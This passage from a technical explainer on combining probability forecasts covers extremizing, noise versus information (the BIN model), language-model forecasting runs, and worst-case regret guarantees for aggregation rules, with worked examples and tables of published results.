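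With high overlap, the fitted factor was only 1.30. Extremizing reduced the error of the fitted average from 0.789 to 0.776, closing about an eighth of the gap to the best aggregate's 0.684. The best aggregate needs a negative weight on one forecast, which this rule does not allow.

The concrete-strength study used one part of the data to train the individual models, a second to fit the weights and the factor, and a third to measure errors.

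| Models combined | Aggregate | Information content | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (no shared predictors) | Simple average | 154.10 | 30.99 | 155.69 |
| 1 and 2 | Fitted average | 153.94 | 31.45 | 156.32 |
| 1 and 2 | Extremized average | 155.45 | 9.86 | 133.23 |
| 1 and 3 (two shared predictors) | Simple average | 118.13 | 16.77 | 177.45 |
| 1 and 3 | Fitted average | 116.59 | 14.37 | 176.59 |
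| 1 and 3 | Extremized average | 117.09 | 8.20 | 169.92 |

For Models 1 and 2, the fitted factor was 1.70 and the extremized average scored 22.5 lower than the simple average. Lower calibration error accounts for 21.1 of this difference. The small rise in information content probably reflects slightly different weights and the grouping of forecasts into bins to estimate it. The remaining calibration error is close to that of the individual models.

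For Models 1 and 3, the factor was 1.44 and the gain was only 7.5. These models share predictors, so their average was less underconfident to begin with. (The fitted pivot for Models 1 and 2 is 36.2. Satopää and Ungar print it with a minus sign, but the linear rule implies a positive value, and strength can't be negative.)

### Extremizing without past outcomes

These methods need a record of similar questions that have already resolved. Satopää and colleagues built an aggregator that needs only the forecasts for a single event. In their model, there is a large pool of small, independent pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share q of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common.

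The best aggregate in this model is a stretched average of probit scores. A probit score is the point on a standard normal curve that has the stated probability to its left, so 0.5 has a score of 0 and 0.7 a score of 0.52. For N forecasters, the factor is

k√(1 − q)/√(1 − kq), where k = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence, and both say 0.7. If they see the same evidence, the extremizing factor is 1 and the aggregate is 0.7. If half of each forecaster's evidence is shared, the factor is 1.44 and the aggregate is 0.77. If they share nothing, the factor is 2.65 and the aggregate is 0.92.

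Satopää and colleagues estimate q and λ from the forecasts themselves. In their model, better-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities further from one half, and forecasters who share evidence tend to agree. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on 44 superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project had picked for their accuracy the year before. The superforecasters predicted 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali, and each event received between 17 and 34 forecasts.

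| Aggregate | Information content | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Average log-odds | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.128 |
| Average probit score | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.128 |
| Partial-information aggregate | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.123 |

The partial-information aggregate did best on both parts of the error. About two thirds of its advantage over the average probability came from lower calibration error. Nearly half of the improvement in the Brier score came from averaging on the log-odds or probit scale, before any extremizing. With only 123 events, a difference of 0.009 could be partly due to chance.

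The model assumes a base rate of one half, but only 23 of the events, or 19%, happened. The aggregator must therefore have moved forecasts between 0.19 and 0.5 towards the observed base rate, when perhaps it should have moved them away from it. It still performed best, possibly because forecasts below 0.19 or above 0.5 move in the same direction whether they are pushed away from 0.19 or from 0.5.

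It is also unclear whether a troop withdrawal and a European banking union should have the same base rate. In their later model, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues give each event its own prior probability, which they estimate from the forecasts. They give more weight to forecasters who seem to have little information, because those forecasters' predictions should stay closest to the prior.

### The same numbers produced by noise

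The main objection to extremizing is that forecasts may differ because of noise. Suppose Forecaster 1 in the two-signal example works out the correct 0.7 or 0.3, then tosses a fair coin and adds or subtracts 0.2. The forecast is then 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0.1 a quarter of the time.

The best aggregate takes the same values as the noisy forecaster, with the same frequencies, so both have a variance of 0.08. No one could tell them apart from the stated numbers alone. But the event happens in only 70% of the cases when the noisy forecaster says 0.9, and in 30% when they say 0.1.

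| Forecast | Stated values | Frequency of the event | Information content | Calibration error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best aggregate | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Simple average | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Forecaster 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 70%, 30% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Noisy Forecaster 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

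The noisy forecaster does no better than someone who always says 0.5. Their forecasts should be moved halfway toward the base rate, whereas the simple average should be moved away from it. This shrinking removes the calibration error and reduces the mean squared error to 0.23. The remaining 0.02 gap from the original forecaster reflects lost information, because a forecast of 0.5 no longer shows whether the signal was positive or negative.

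Noise would also distort estimates of q and λ made from the forecasts alone. It tends to move forecasts further from one half, which raises the estimated amount of information, and it makes forecasters disagree, which lowers the estimated overlap. Both errors lead to more extremizing.

### How much noise cancels the need to extremize

A single noisy forecast should be shrunk, but averaging several forecasts reduces the noise. Suppose each of N forecasters reports a calibrated forecast plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let V be the variance of the simple average of the noise-free forecasts, and let D be their expected spread around that average.

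The covariance between the average and the outcome is V + D, as it is for any average of calibrated forecasts, and unrelated noise doesn't change it. The variance of the average rises from V to V + σ²/N. The best factor is therefore

α = (V + D)/(V + σ²/N).

It is above 1 when D is greater than σ²/N, so an average needs extremizing when the disagreement due to different information exceeds the noise that remains after averaging. The following cases use two forecasters with signals like those in the two-signal example.

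| What the two forecasters see | Noise in each forecast | Expected spread of the stated forecasts | Best factor | Error of the average | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different signals | None | 0.02 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Different signals | ±0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same signal | None | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same signal | ±0.2 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.223 |

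Two forecasters with different signals and no noise disagree exactly as much, on average, as two forecasters with the same signal and noise of ±0.2. The first pair's average needs to be doubled and the second pair's needs to shrink by a third, so the amount of disagreement does not show which correction to use.

As the number of forecasters grows, σ²/N goes to zero, but D may not. A large crowd's average can therefore need extremizing even if every forecaster is very noisy. Satopää reaches a related conclusion for forecasters who make random mistakes in interpreting their information. Under mild conditions, averages and similar rules remain inefficient however many forecasters there are, because the noise cancels but the problem with averaging calibrated forecasts remains.

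This cancellation requires independent noise. If all the forecasters read the same misleading article, averaging won't remove its effect.

### The measurement-error view

An older approach, the measurement-error framework, attributes all disagreement among forecasters to noise. It assumes that each event has a true probability θ, which every forecaster sees with random error. In one version, the log-odds of each forecast equal the log-odds of θ plus an independent normal error. Averaging is then the natural way to combine the forecasts.

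A forecast that is centred on the true probability in this sense need not be calibrated. When the true probability given their signal is 0.7, the noisy forecaster above says 0.9 and 0.5 equally often, so their forecasts average 0.7. But when they say 0.9, the event happens only 70% of the time.

Noise can also be a reason to extremize an average probability, if the noise is in the forecasters' log-odds. Suppose θ is 0.9 and each forecaster's log-odds are too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. Half the forecasters say 0.96 and half say 0.77, so their average probability is 0.86. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, an error that lowers the log-odds of a high forecast changes its probability more than an equal error that raises them. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.9.

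A similar argument supports using the median instead of the average probability. Alur and colleagues report scores for two human groups on 498 ForecastBench questions. The median of about eight superforecasters scored 0.1110, against 0.1123 for their average. In a public survey with about 49 responses per question, the median scored 0.145 and the average 0.159. Careless or extreme answers could also produce this pattern, because they affect an average more than a median.

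Satopää, Jensen and colleagues think the measurement-error account is implausible for forecasting tournaments because it requires people to apply the same procedure to the same data while making many small, unrelated mistakes. They compared the two accounts on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's 100 most active participants. Their aggregator uses the forecasts to estimate how much each person knows and how much of that information others also have. They compared it with the average probability, the median, and averages of probit scores and log-odds.

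The most accurate of the averages used log-odds. With at least ten forecasters, the partial-information aggregator did better, reducing the root mean squared error by about 2% for events 90 to 120 days from their expected resolution, 17% at 60 to 90 days, and 21% at 30 to 60 days. The 21% reduction is equivalent to a reduction of nearly 38% in mean squared error. The averages stopped improving after about 30 forecasters, while the partial-information aggregator kept improving up to 65, the largest group tested.

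The estimates also matched what the researchers knew about the participants. Superforecasters had an average information score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people who worked alone. Two superforecasters from the same team had a relatively high estimated overlap.

This is good evidence that the forecasters had different information. It is weaker evidence that noise was unimportant, because the winning aggregator differed from its rivals both in extremizing and in weighting forecasters unequally. Unequal weights can help even when much of the disagreement is noise, and a model without a noise term necessarily treats any noise as information.

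### Estimating bias, information and noise together

The bias-information-noise model, or BIN, allows both explanations at once. Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published it in *Management Science* in 2021. It assumes that each event depends on a hidden score with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, and that the event happens when the score is above zero. Each forecaster receives a signal about this score, with three properties:

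- Bias is a constant shift in the signal, which makes the forecasts too high or too low overall.
- Information, γ, is the covariance between the signal and the hidden score. It runs from 0, when the forecaster knows nothing, to 1, when they know the outcome.
- Noise, δ, is the part of the signal's variance that has nothing to do with the score.

The forecaster turns the signal into a probability as if the signal had no bias or noise. If both are zero, the forecast is calibrated and the model reduces to the partial information model with normal distributions.

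Information and noise both make a forecaster's probabilities vary, but only information makes them vary with the outcome, so separating the two requires resolved questions. The Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for bias, information and noise, and updates them using the outcomes and the forecasts of two groups, such as trained and untrained forecasters. It then estimates how much each contributes to the difference in the groups' expected Brier scores.

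BIN's terms do not correspond one for one to the parts of the three-part split. Suppose an event has a base rate of one half and a forecaster has γ = 0.5 and no bias. Without noise, their expected Brier score is 0.167. Noise of δ = 0.25 raises it to 0.205, and recalibrating the noisy forecasts would lower it only to 0.196. Of the 0.038 increase, about 0.009 is calibration error and 0.029 is lost information content. In BIN, the whole increase counts as noise, because the forecaster still has the same underlying signal.

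The difference matters to someone who can ask for more forecasts, because averaging many forecasts based on the same signal but with independent noise could remove almost all of the 0.038, while recalibration removes only the 0.009.

Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, where training in probability, teamwork, and selection of the best performers had each improved accuracy. Noise reduction contributed consistently to all three improvements, which makes it hard to argue that forecasters in these tournaments disagreed only because they knew different things. This is compatible with the success of extremizing on the same project's data, because an average of dozens of forecasts contains little of each person's noise.

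### Repeated runs of a language model

Language models make noise easier to study, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question many times. The AIA Forecaster, a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, ran OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question and combined the answers. Each run searched the news independently, so some of the disagreement may reflect different information as well as noise. Alur and colleagues report these Brier scores on the same 498 ForecastBench questions:

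| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Average log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling with a factor of √3 | 0.1076 |

Averaging the ten runs reduced the score by 0.0042. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this gain estimates the runs' average squared distance from their mean. If the runs were independent, a single run would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 around the model's long-run average for the question, and averaging many more runs would reduce the score by only about another 0.0005. The calculation is rough, because another random choice of single runs scored 0.1199. It fits the diminishing returns that Alur and colleagues found on a larger set of questions, where most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

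Multiplying the log-odds then reduced the score by more than averaging had. Platt scaling and the full system have the same reported score, 0.1076. The full system also includes a supervisor model that checks disagreements between the runs, so the supervisor may account for some of that gain. It cannot account for the score of 0.1085, because the method with that score combines the ten forecasts directly.

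Alur and colleagues attribute the gain from extremizing mainly to the model's caution. For example, when asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later, the model calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Averaging more runs would not remove this caution, because it affects every run. Extremizing can remove it, even if the runs share all their information.

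The best correction depended on the data available for fitting. A Platt factor fitted on ForecastBench itself, with each question left out in turn, scored 0.1071. Fitted on a different benchmark, it scored 0.1104, worse than the fixed factor of √3. Isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never slopes downward, scored 0.1097 when fitted on ForecastBench and 0.1134 when fitted on the other benchmark. Straight-line regression scored 0.1119 and 0.1125, worse than Platt scaling in both cases. A correction learned on one set of questions may therefore be too specific to use on another.

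Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used BIN to compare models with different training. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 7,000 resolved news questions, rewarding each version with a different strictly proper scoring rule. Each version then answered each of 965 new questions five times. Every answer to a question used the same news summaries, so differences between answers could not come from different sources.

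| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | Main pattern in the BIN estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | Largest gain from information, little from noise |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | Low bias and the least noise |
| Beta(2,8), with more weight on low probabilities | 0.1677 | Largest gain from reduced bias |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | Gains from bias and information, partly offset by more noise |
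| Beta(8,8), with more weight near one half | 0.1731 | High information, but the most noise |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | Baseline |

The scores of the Brier-trained and log-trained versions differ by only 0.0005, but by the model's estimates, the Brier-trained version extracts more information from the articles, while the log-trained version gives more consistent answers. If these estimates are right, averaging repeated answers should help the Brier-trained version more, because it has more noise to remove. Turtel and colleagues similarly suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may suit someone who can combine repeated forecasts, and a consistent one may suit someone who acts on a single answer.

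The evidence is limited because most of the comparison rests on one training run per scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic conditions with three random seeds. The contrast between information and noise persisted, but small differences in overall score did not always persist. The BIN estimates also assume normal distributions. They divide up the improvement that the BIN model predicts, which differed from the observed improvement by one to two percent of the untrained model's Brier score.

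### When to extremize and when to shrink

With enough past outcomes from similar questions, a forecaster can choose a linear correction without separating information from noise. The slope from regressing outcomes on the average forecast reflects the combined effects of different information, noise and habitual caution. A slope above 1 means the average should be extremized, and a slope below 1 means it should be shrunk. The slope applies only to the way of combining forecasts it was estimated for, because averaging more forecasters can raise it from below 1 to above 1.

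Without past outcomes, the decision depends on what one knows about the forecasters. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a coin drawn from a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the drawn coin land heads once and put the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3. The best aggregate is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 4/5 if they saw separate tosses. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so choosing between these aggregates requires knowing how the forecasters got their evidence.

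Satopää and colleagues generally expect averages to need more extremizing when the forecasters are numerous, expert and from different backgrounds. They expect averages to need less when forecasters work together, share sources or face hard questions. Their model also implies that, if forecasters have different amounts of information, an average of probit scores is more likely to need extremizing than shrinking on any given question.

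Expertise can also reduce the need for extremizing. Satopää and colleagues report that averages from teams of superforecasters often need little or none, because each member has already used most of the team's information. However, Alur and colleagues found that the best log-odds factor in hindsight for the superforecasters in the ForecastBench data was 1.72. Knowing that a group is made up of superforecasters is therefore a poor guide to the factor unless we also know how the group worked and how its forecasts were combined.

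Shrinking makes most sense for a single noisy forecaster, or for a few who rely on the same evidence. Reducing the noise first is better where possible. When the two forecasters with different signals each add noise of ±0.2, the best factor is 1, so extremizing their average doesn't reduce its error of 0.21. If each of them can answer the same question many times with fresh noise, averaging each forecaster's own answers recovers the original forecast of 0.7 or 0.3. The average of the two recovered forecasts has an error of 0.19, and doubling its distance from the base rate reduces the error to 0.17.

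## Ranking aggregators when the forecasters' information is unknown

In the two-headed-coin example, two forecasts of 2/3 should combine to 2/3 if the forecasters saw the same flip and to 4/5 if they saw different flips. Someone who does not know which is the case cannot say which aggregator is better.

A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and says 0. Consider two rules that both return 0 whenever either forecaster says 0. They differ only when both forecasters say 2/3, which one rule leaves at 2/3 and the other raises to 4/5. Their expected squared errors are:

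| What the forecasters saw | Rule that returns 2/3 | Rule that returns 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same flip | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Separate flips | 0.111 | 0.100 |

Expected squared error is an average over a joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, so it ranks aggregators only for that distribution.

### What unresolved forecasts can reveal

A long record of forecasts can sometimes identify the distribution before any question resolves. If the two forecasters see separate flips, one will sometimes say 2/3 while the other says 0, which never happens when they see the same flip.

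Satopää and colleagues give an example where this does not work. In terms of the two-signal example, let the event have probability 0.5 + 0.2s₁ + 0.2s₂ + cs₁s₂. The last term averages to zero for anyone who sees only one signal, so each forecaster says 0.7 or 0.3 whatever the value of c, and the four pairs of forecasts stay equally likely. But the best aggregate depends on c:

| Forecasts | Best aggregate if c = 0.1 | Best aggregate if c = −0.1 |
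|---|---|---|
| Both 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Using the correct column gives an error of 0.16, while using the wrong one gives 0.20, which is worse than the simple average's 0.19. Unresolved forecasts can't show which column is correct, however many there are.

The simple average scores 0.19 in both cases. When forecasters are calibrated, the covariance between each forecast and the outcome equals the variance of the forecast. The error of any weighted sum of the forecasts therefore depends only on Var(Y) and on the means, variances and covariances of the forecasts. One can rank weighted sums of calibrated forecasts without outcomes, but ranking other rules generally requires outcomes.

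The light with two switches (an exclusive-or, in computer science) is the extreme case. Both forecasters say 1/2, exactly as two people who know nothing would.

### Regret

One response is to judge each aggregator by its worst performance over a class of joint distributions. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) introduced this approach for someone who must combine forecasts once, with no record to learn from. The paper's opening example is a day in Tel Aviv for which three weather services put the chance of rain at 60%, 77% and 90%.

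For a given joint distribution, an aggregator's regret is its expected squared error minus that of the oracular aggregate, which uses everything the forecasters know. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret over the class of distributions. Without subtracting the oracular error, the worst case would tend to be an event that nobody could predict, so the worst-case error would be a poor measure of the aggregator.

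Arieli and colleagues prove that regret equals the expected squared distance between the aggregate and the oracular aggregate. This follows from the earlier result that a forecast's expected squared error exceeds that of the best forecast from the same information by the expected squared distance between the two forecasts. Here the best forecast is the oracular aggregate, which uses everything the forecasters know. Regret is therefore never negative, and it does not depend on outcomes once we know the two aggregates.

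The three-part split gives another expression for the same quantity. The variance of the outcome cancels and the oracular aggregate is calibrated, so

regret = information content of the oracular aggregate − information content of the aggregate + calibration error of the aggregate.

In the original two-signal example, the simple average's regret is 0.08 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.02, which is entirely calibration error. Its regret in the light-switch example is 0.25 − 0 + 0 = 0.25, and all of that comes from missing information.

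### No restriction on what the forecasters know

A forecast of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 whatever the outcome, so always forecasting 1/2 keeps regret from exceeding 1/4. Arieli and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a lower regret. In the light-switch example, no rule can do better than return 1/2, while the oracular aggregate is always right, so every rule has a regret of at least 1/4.

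The limit is still 1/4 if the benchmark is the best aggregate, which uses only the forecasts and the joint distribution. This may seem a fairer benchmark than the oracular aggregate, which no formula applied to the forecasts could match. To prove the limit, Arieli and colleagues construct two distributions in which every forecast is very slightly above or below 1/2. The forecasters are on the same side of 1/2 exactly when the event happens under one distribution, and exactly when it does not under the other. The best aggregate makes no errors in either case, but someone who does not know which distribution applies can hardly do better than always forecasting 1/2.

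A useful guarantee therefore requires some assumption about how the forecasters' information fits together.

### One forecaster knows strictly more

Suppose one of two forecasters knows everything the other knows and perhaps more, but we don't know which one. The oracular aggregate is the better-informed forecaster's forecast.

The simple average does worst when one forecaster knows only that the base rate is 1/2 and the other knows the outcome. The average is then 1/4 or 3/4, always 1/4 away from the outcome, so its regret is 1/16 = 0.0625.

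Following whichever forecast is further from 1/2 would solve that case, but this rule's worst case is worse. Suppose the less-informed forecaster says 0.2 or 0.8 equally often. When the less-informed forecaster says 0.2, the better-informed one says 0 with probability 5/7 and 0.7 with probability 2/7. When the less-informed forecaster says 0.8, the better-informed one says 1 with probability 5/7 and 0.3 with probability 2/7. The rule then follows the less-informed forecaster 2/7 of the time, and each time it is 0.5 away from the better-informed forecast, so its regret is at least 2/7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.071.

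Arieli and colleagues propose a compromise between these two, which they call the precision scheme. It weights each forecast x in proportion to 1/(x(1 − x)), so forecasts near 0 or 1 count for more. If the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart, it uses the square roots of these weights. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, it returns 0.82, while the simple average is 0.75. Its worst-case regret is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, and no rule has a lower worst-case regret.

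One example proves the limit. Suppose the less-informed forecaster says 0.191 or 0.809 equally often, and the better-informed forecaster then either becomes certain or switches to the other of these two numbers. On 23.6% of occasions, the two forecasts are 0.191 and 0.809, and the aggregator cannot tell whose is better. If each forecaster is equally likely to be the better-informed one, the aggregator's best response is 0.5, which is 0.309 away from the correct forecast. These occasions therefore add 0.236 × 0.309² = 0.0225 to the mean squared error.

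### Independent evidence and an unknown base rate

Many economic models assume that the forecasters' signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. Separate flips of the same coin satisfy this condition. The signals in the two-signal example do not, because fixing the outcome makes them dependent.

Under this assumption, the oracular aggregate depends only on the two forecasts and the base rate b:

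x₁x₂(1 − b) / [x₁x₂(1 − b) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)b].

Two forecasts of 2/3 give 4/5 when b = 1/2, as in the coin example. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) show how much the base rate matters in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*. If it rains on 30% of days and both forecasters say 50%, each has evidence that favours rain, and the oracular aggregate is 70%. If it rained on 70% of days, the same two forecasts would give 30%.

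Someone who does not know the base rate has to guess it. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two forecasts as the guess, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.0260. In the worst case, the base rate is 0.12 and one forecaster knows only the base rate, and so forecasts 0.12. When the other forecasts 0.746, the correct aggregate is also 0.746, but averaging the forecasts gives a guessed base rate of 0.433 and an aggregate of 0.34. A slight adjustment to the guess reduces the worst-case regret to 0.0250. They prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225, the same limit as when one forecaster knows strictly more than the other.

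Later work has nearly closed the gap. Guo and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the aggregator and the other chooses the joint distribution, and they use an algorithm to search for the best aggregator. The rule it found has a worst-case regret of 0.0226 and differs from the earlier schemes mainly when both forecasters are nearly certain. If both say 0.9, the scheme that estimates the base rate from the average returns 0.9, while the computed rule returns a more extreme forecast.

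Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, reach 0.022599 with a simple rule that adds the two forecasts' log-odds, multiplies the sum by a constant, and converts the result back to a probability.

These improvements are small compared with the gap between all of these rules and the simple average, whose worst case is still 0.0625. But a rule with a better worst case may not do better on a particular set of questions. In the two-signal example, the precision scheme and the scheme that guesses the base rate both return 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, as the simple average does, so all three have an error of 0.19.

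### Why the same schemes have higher regret in the 2026 paper

Chen and colleagues also report worst-case regrets for the older schemes, and most of their figures are higher than the original ones. The regret rises from 0.0260 to 0.0311 for the scheme that guesses the base rate from the average, and from 0.0250 to 0.0303 for the adjusted version. They use the same formulas but take the worst case over a larger class of joint distributions.

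In the original model, the forecasters' signals are evidence about the outcome itself, such as whether it will rain, so enough independent evidence would reveal the outcome. In the new model, the signals are evidence about a hidden condition, such as the state of the atmosphere, which has two possible values. The event's probability depends on that value, and the two probabilities can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The original model is the special case in which they are 0 and 1.

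Suppose the chance of rain is 20% in one of two equally common kinds of weather and 80% in the other. If both forecasters say 0.8, both are certain which kind of weather it is, and the correct aggregate is 0.8. The original formula with a base rate of 1/2 would give 0.94, so a rule that suits the original model can extremize too much in the new one.

| Class of joint distributions, for two forecasters | Simple average | Best rule found | No rule can guarantee less than |
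|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One forecaster knows strictly more | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Signals independent given the outcome | 0.0625 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| Signals independent given a hidden condition | 0.0625 | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

The 0.0255 in the last row comes from the log-odds rule with a multiplier of 0.585, equivalent to averaging the log-odds and extremizing by 1.17. The limit of 0.0234 is higher than the 0.0226 that rules achieve in the original model, so not knowing the two probabilities makes the problem strictly harder. The simple average's figure stays the same because its worst case already belongs to the smaller class.

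Chen and colleagues also ask how much it would help to know how often each forecaster states each number. If one forecaster knows strictly more, knowing this removes all regret, because the aggregator can tell whom to follow. It also removes all regret when signals are independent given the outcome, because the aggregator can calculate the base rate, which equals a calibrated forecaster's average forecast. With a hidden condition, however, the best guarantee is still between 0.0225 and 0.0228, and with no restriction it is still 0.25.

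### More forecasters can mean more regret

A larger group does not make the problem easier. Arieli and colleagues prove that if n forecasters' signals are equally informative and independent given the outcome, the lowest worst-case regret that any rule can guarantee tends to 1/4 as n grows.

Suppose 75% of a very large crowd say 0.75 and the other 25% say 0.25. If the base rate is 0.5, this split occurs when the event is going to happen. If the base rate is 0.7, the same split occurs when the event is not going to happen, because if it were, 96% of the crowd would say 0.75. Someone who knows the base rate can therefore predict the outcome almost perfectly, but without it they may not be able to predict the outcome at all. Arieli and colleagues chain many such cases together so that nearly every split of the crowd is ambiguous.

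The regret grows because the benchmark improves with each new forecaster. If the benchmark were the best individual forecaster, following any one of these equally good forecasters would give zero regret. The lower bound on regret with n forecasters is 1/4 − 3√(ln n/n), which is negative until n reaches about 1,000, so the result is uninformative for smaller panels.

### The share of the achievable improvement

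A regret of 0.02 is small if the forecasters know a lot and serious if they know very little. For a quantity such as GDP growth, it also depends on the units. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore use a ratio. They divide the aggregator's improvement over the base rate by the oracular aggregate's improvement:

(Var(Y) − error of the aggregate) / (Var(Y) − error of the oracular aggregate).

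A forecaster who states the base rate scores 0, and the oracular aggregate scores 1. In the two-signal example, each forecaster achieves (0.25 − 0.21)/(0.25 − 0.17) = 50% of the possible improvement, and the simple average achieves 75%. For a single joint distribution, the ratio ranks aggregators in the same order as expected squared error, and it can change the order only when we compare worst cases across several distributions.

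The light-switch example also rules out any positive guarantee here, because neither signal is useful without the other. Economists call such signals complements. Signals are substitutes when each is less useful to someone who already knows the others.

The simplest version of this condition, weak substitutes, requires that the reduction in squared error from learning a signal never grows as one learns more of the other signals. With two forecasters, their separate improvements then add up to at least the improvement from knowing both signals, so picking one forecaster at random achieves at least half of that improvement on average.

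No rule can guarantee more than half of the possible improvement under this condition alone. Suppose that half the time both forecasters are told the outcome, and the other half each sees one of the two light switches. Both know which situation they are in. One signal halves the expected squared error and the other removes the rest, so the signals satisfy the condition. But when the forecasters see the switches, both say 1/2, so no rule can achieve the remaining half of the possible improvement.

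Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a stronger condition, projective substitutes. It applies to any two groups of forecasters, A and B, where A predicts the forecast that B would make by pooling its members' information. Telling both groups what some further forecaster knows must not increase A's expected squared error in this prediction. The light-switch example violates this condition. A forecaster who sees one switch knows that the other will forecast 1/2, but if the other learns about both switches, their forecast becomes 0 or 1 and is impossible to predict from one switch. Forecasts of a sum of independent pieces of evidence, as in several earlier examples, always satisfy the condition.

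### What averaging and extremizing can guarantee

The stronger condition helps because it puts a lower bound on how far apart the two forecasts are. Let V be the variance of the oracular aggregate, and let g₁ and g₂ be the expected squared distances from each forecast to it, which measure how much each forecaster could gain from the other's information. Let D be the expected squared distance between the two forecasts. By the spread identity, the simple average's regret is (g₁ + g₂)/2 − D/4. Projective substitutes implies that D is at least as large as both g₁ and g₂, and therefore at least their average, so the regret is at most ⅜(g₁ + g₂). Weak substitutes makes g₁ + g₂ at most V, so the simple average loses at most three eighths of the possible improvement and achieves at least 62.5% of it.

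Averaging gains a lot if the forecasters disagree a lot, and if they agree closely, neither has much to learn from the other. Neyman and Roughgarden use a sharper version of this argument to prove a guarantee of 70.6%, and no rule that uses only the two forecasts can guarantee more.

Someone who also knows the base rate can do better by extremizing. Moving the average of two forecasts 1.292 times as far from the base rate guarantees 76.0%, again the best possible. The proof uses two distributions that produce the same forecast frequencies but require opposite aggregates when the forecasters disagree. Seeing more forecasts without their outcomes would therefore not raise the guarantee.

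| Forecasters | Simple average | Upper limit without the base rate | Extremized average, base rate known | Extremizing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.360 | 0.412 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.248 | 0.265 | 0.314 | 1.58 |

The guarantees fall as the group grows because the oracular aggregate can use evidence that cannot be inferred from the forecasts. Neyman shows that with k forecasters, even someone who knows the joint distribution cannot always achieve more than 4k/(k + 1)² of the possible improvement. For two forecasters this limit is 8/9, the fraction the best aggregate achieves in the earlier example with three pieces of evidence.

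The recommended extremizing factor rises with the number of forecasters but never exceeds √3, about 1.73. The ideal factor would be k if k forecasters had entirely separate information and 1 if they all had the same information. The recommended factor has to give acceptable results in both cases. It is a fallback for people who have no outcomes from which to fit a factor.

The √3 that the AIA Forecaster applied to log-odds also comes from this analysis. The guarantee covers only the linear rule, which can give values outside the range 0 to 1. Neyman leaves open which rule would be robust for probabilities, but suggests extremizing the log-odds as a natural candidate.

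### Difference and ratio can favour different rules

The criterion affects the choice of aggregator even in a simple problem. Suppose each of two forecasters says 0.7 or 0.3, and they either see separate signals, as in the two-signal example, or see the same signal. The base rate is 1/2, and we must choose one extremizing factor for both cases. As before, the ideal factor is 2 for separate signals and 1 for a shared signal, and the oracular errors are 0.17 and 0.21, respectively.

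| What we want to keep low in the worse case | Best factor | Regret with separate signals | Regret with the same signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 1 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Regret | 1.41 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Share of the possible improvement lost | 1.33 | 0.0089 | 0.0044 |
| Error divided by the oracular error | 1.44 | 0.0063 | 0.0077 |

Minimizing the larger error means not extremizing at all, because the error is always larger when both forecasters see the same signal. Using the share of improvement leads to a smaller extremizing factor than using regret. There is less to gain in the same-signal case, so the same regret is a larger share of the possible gain.

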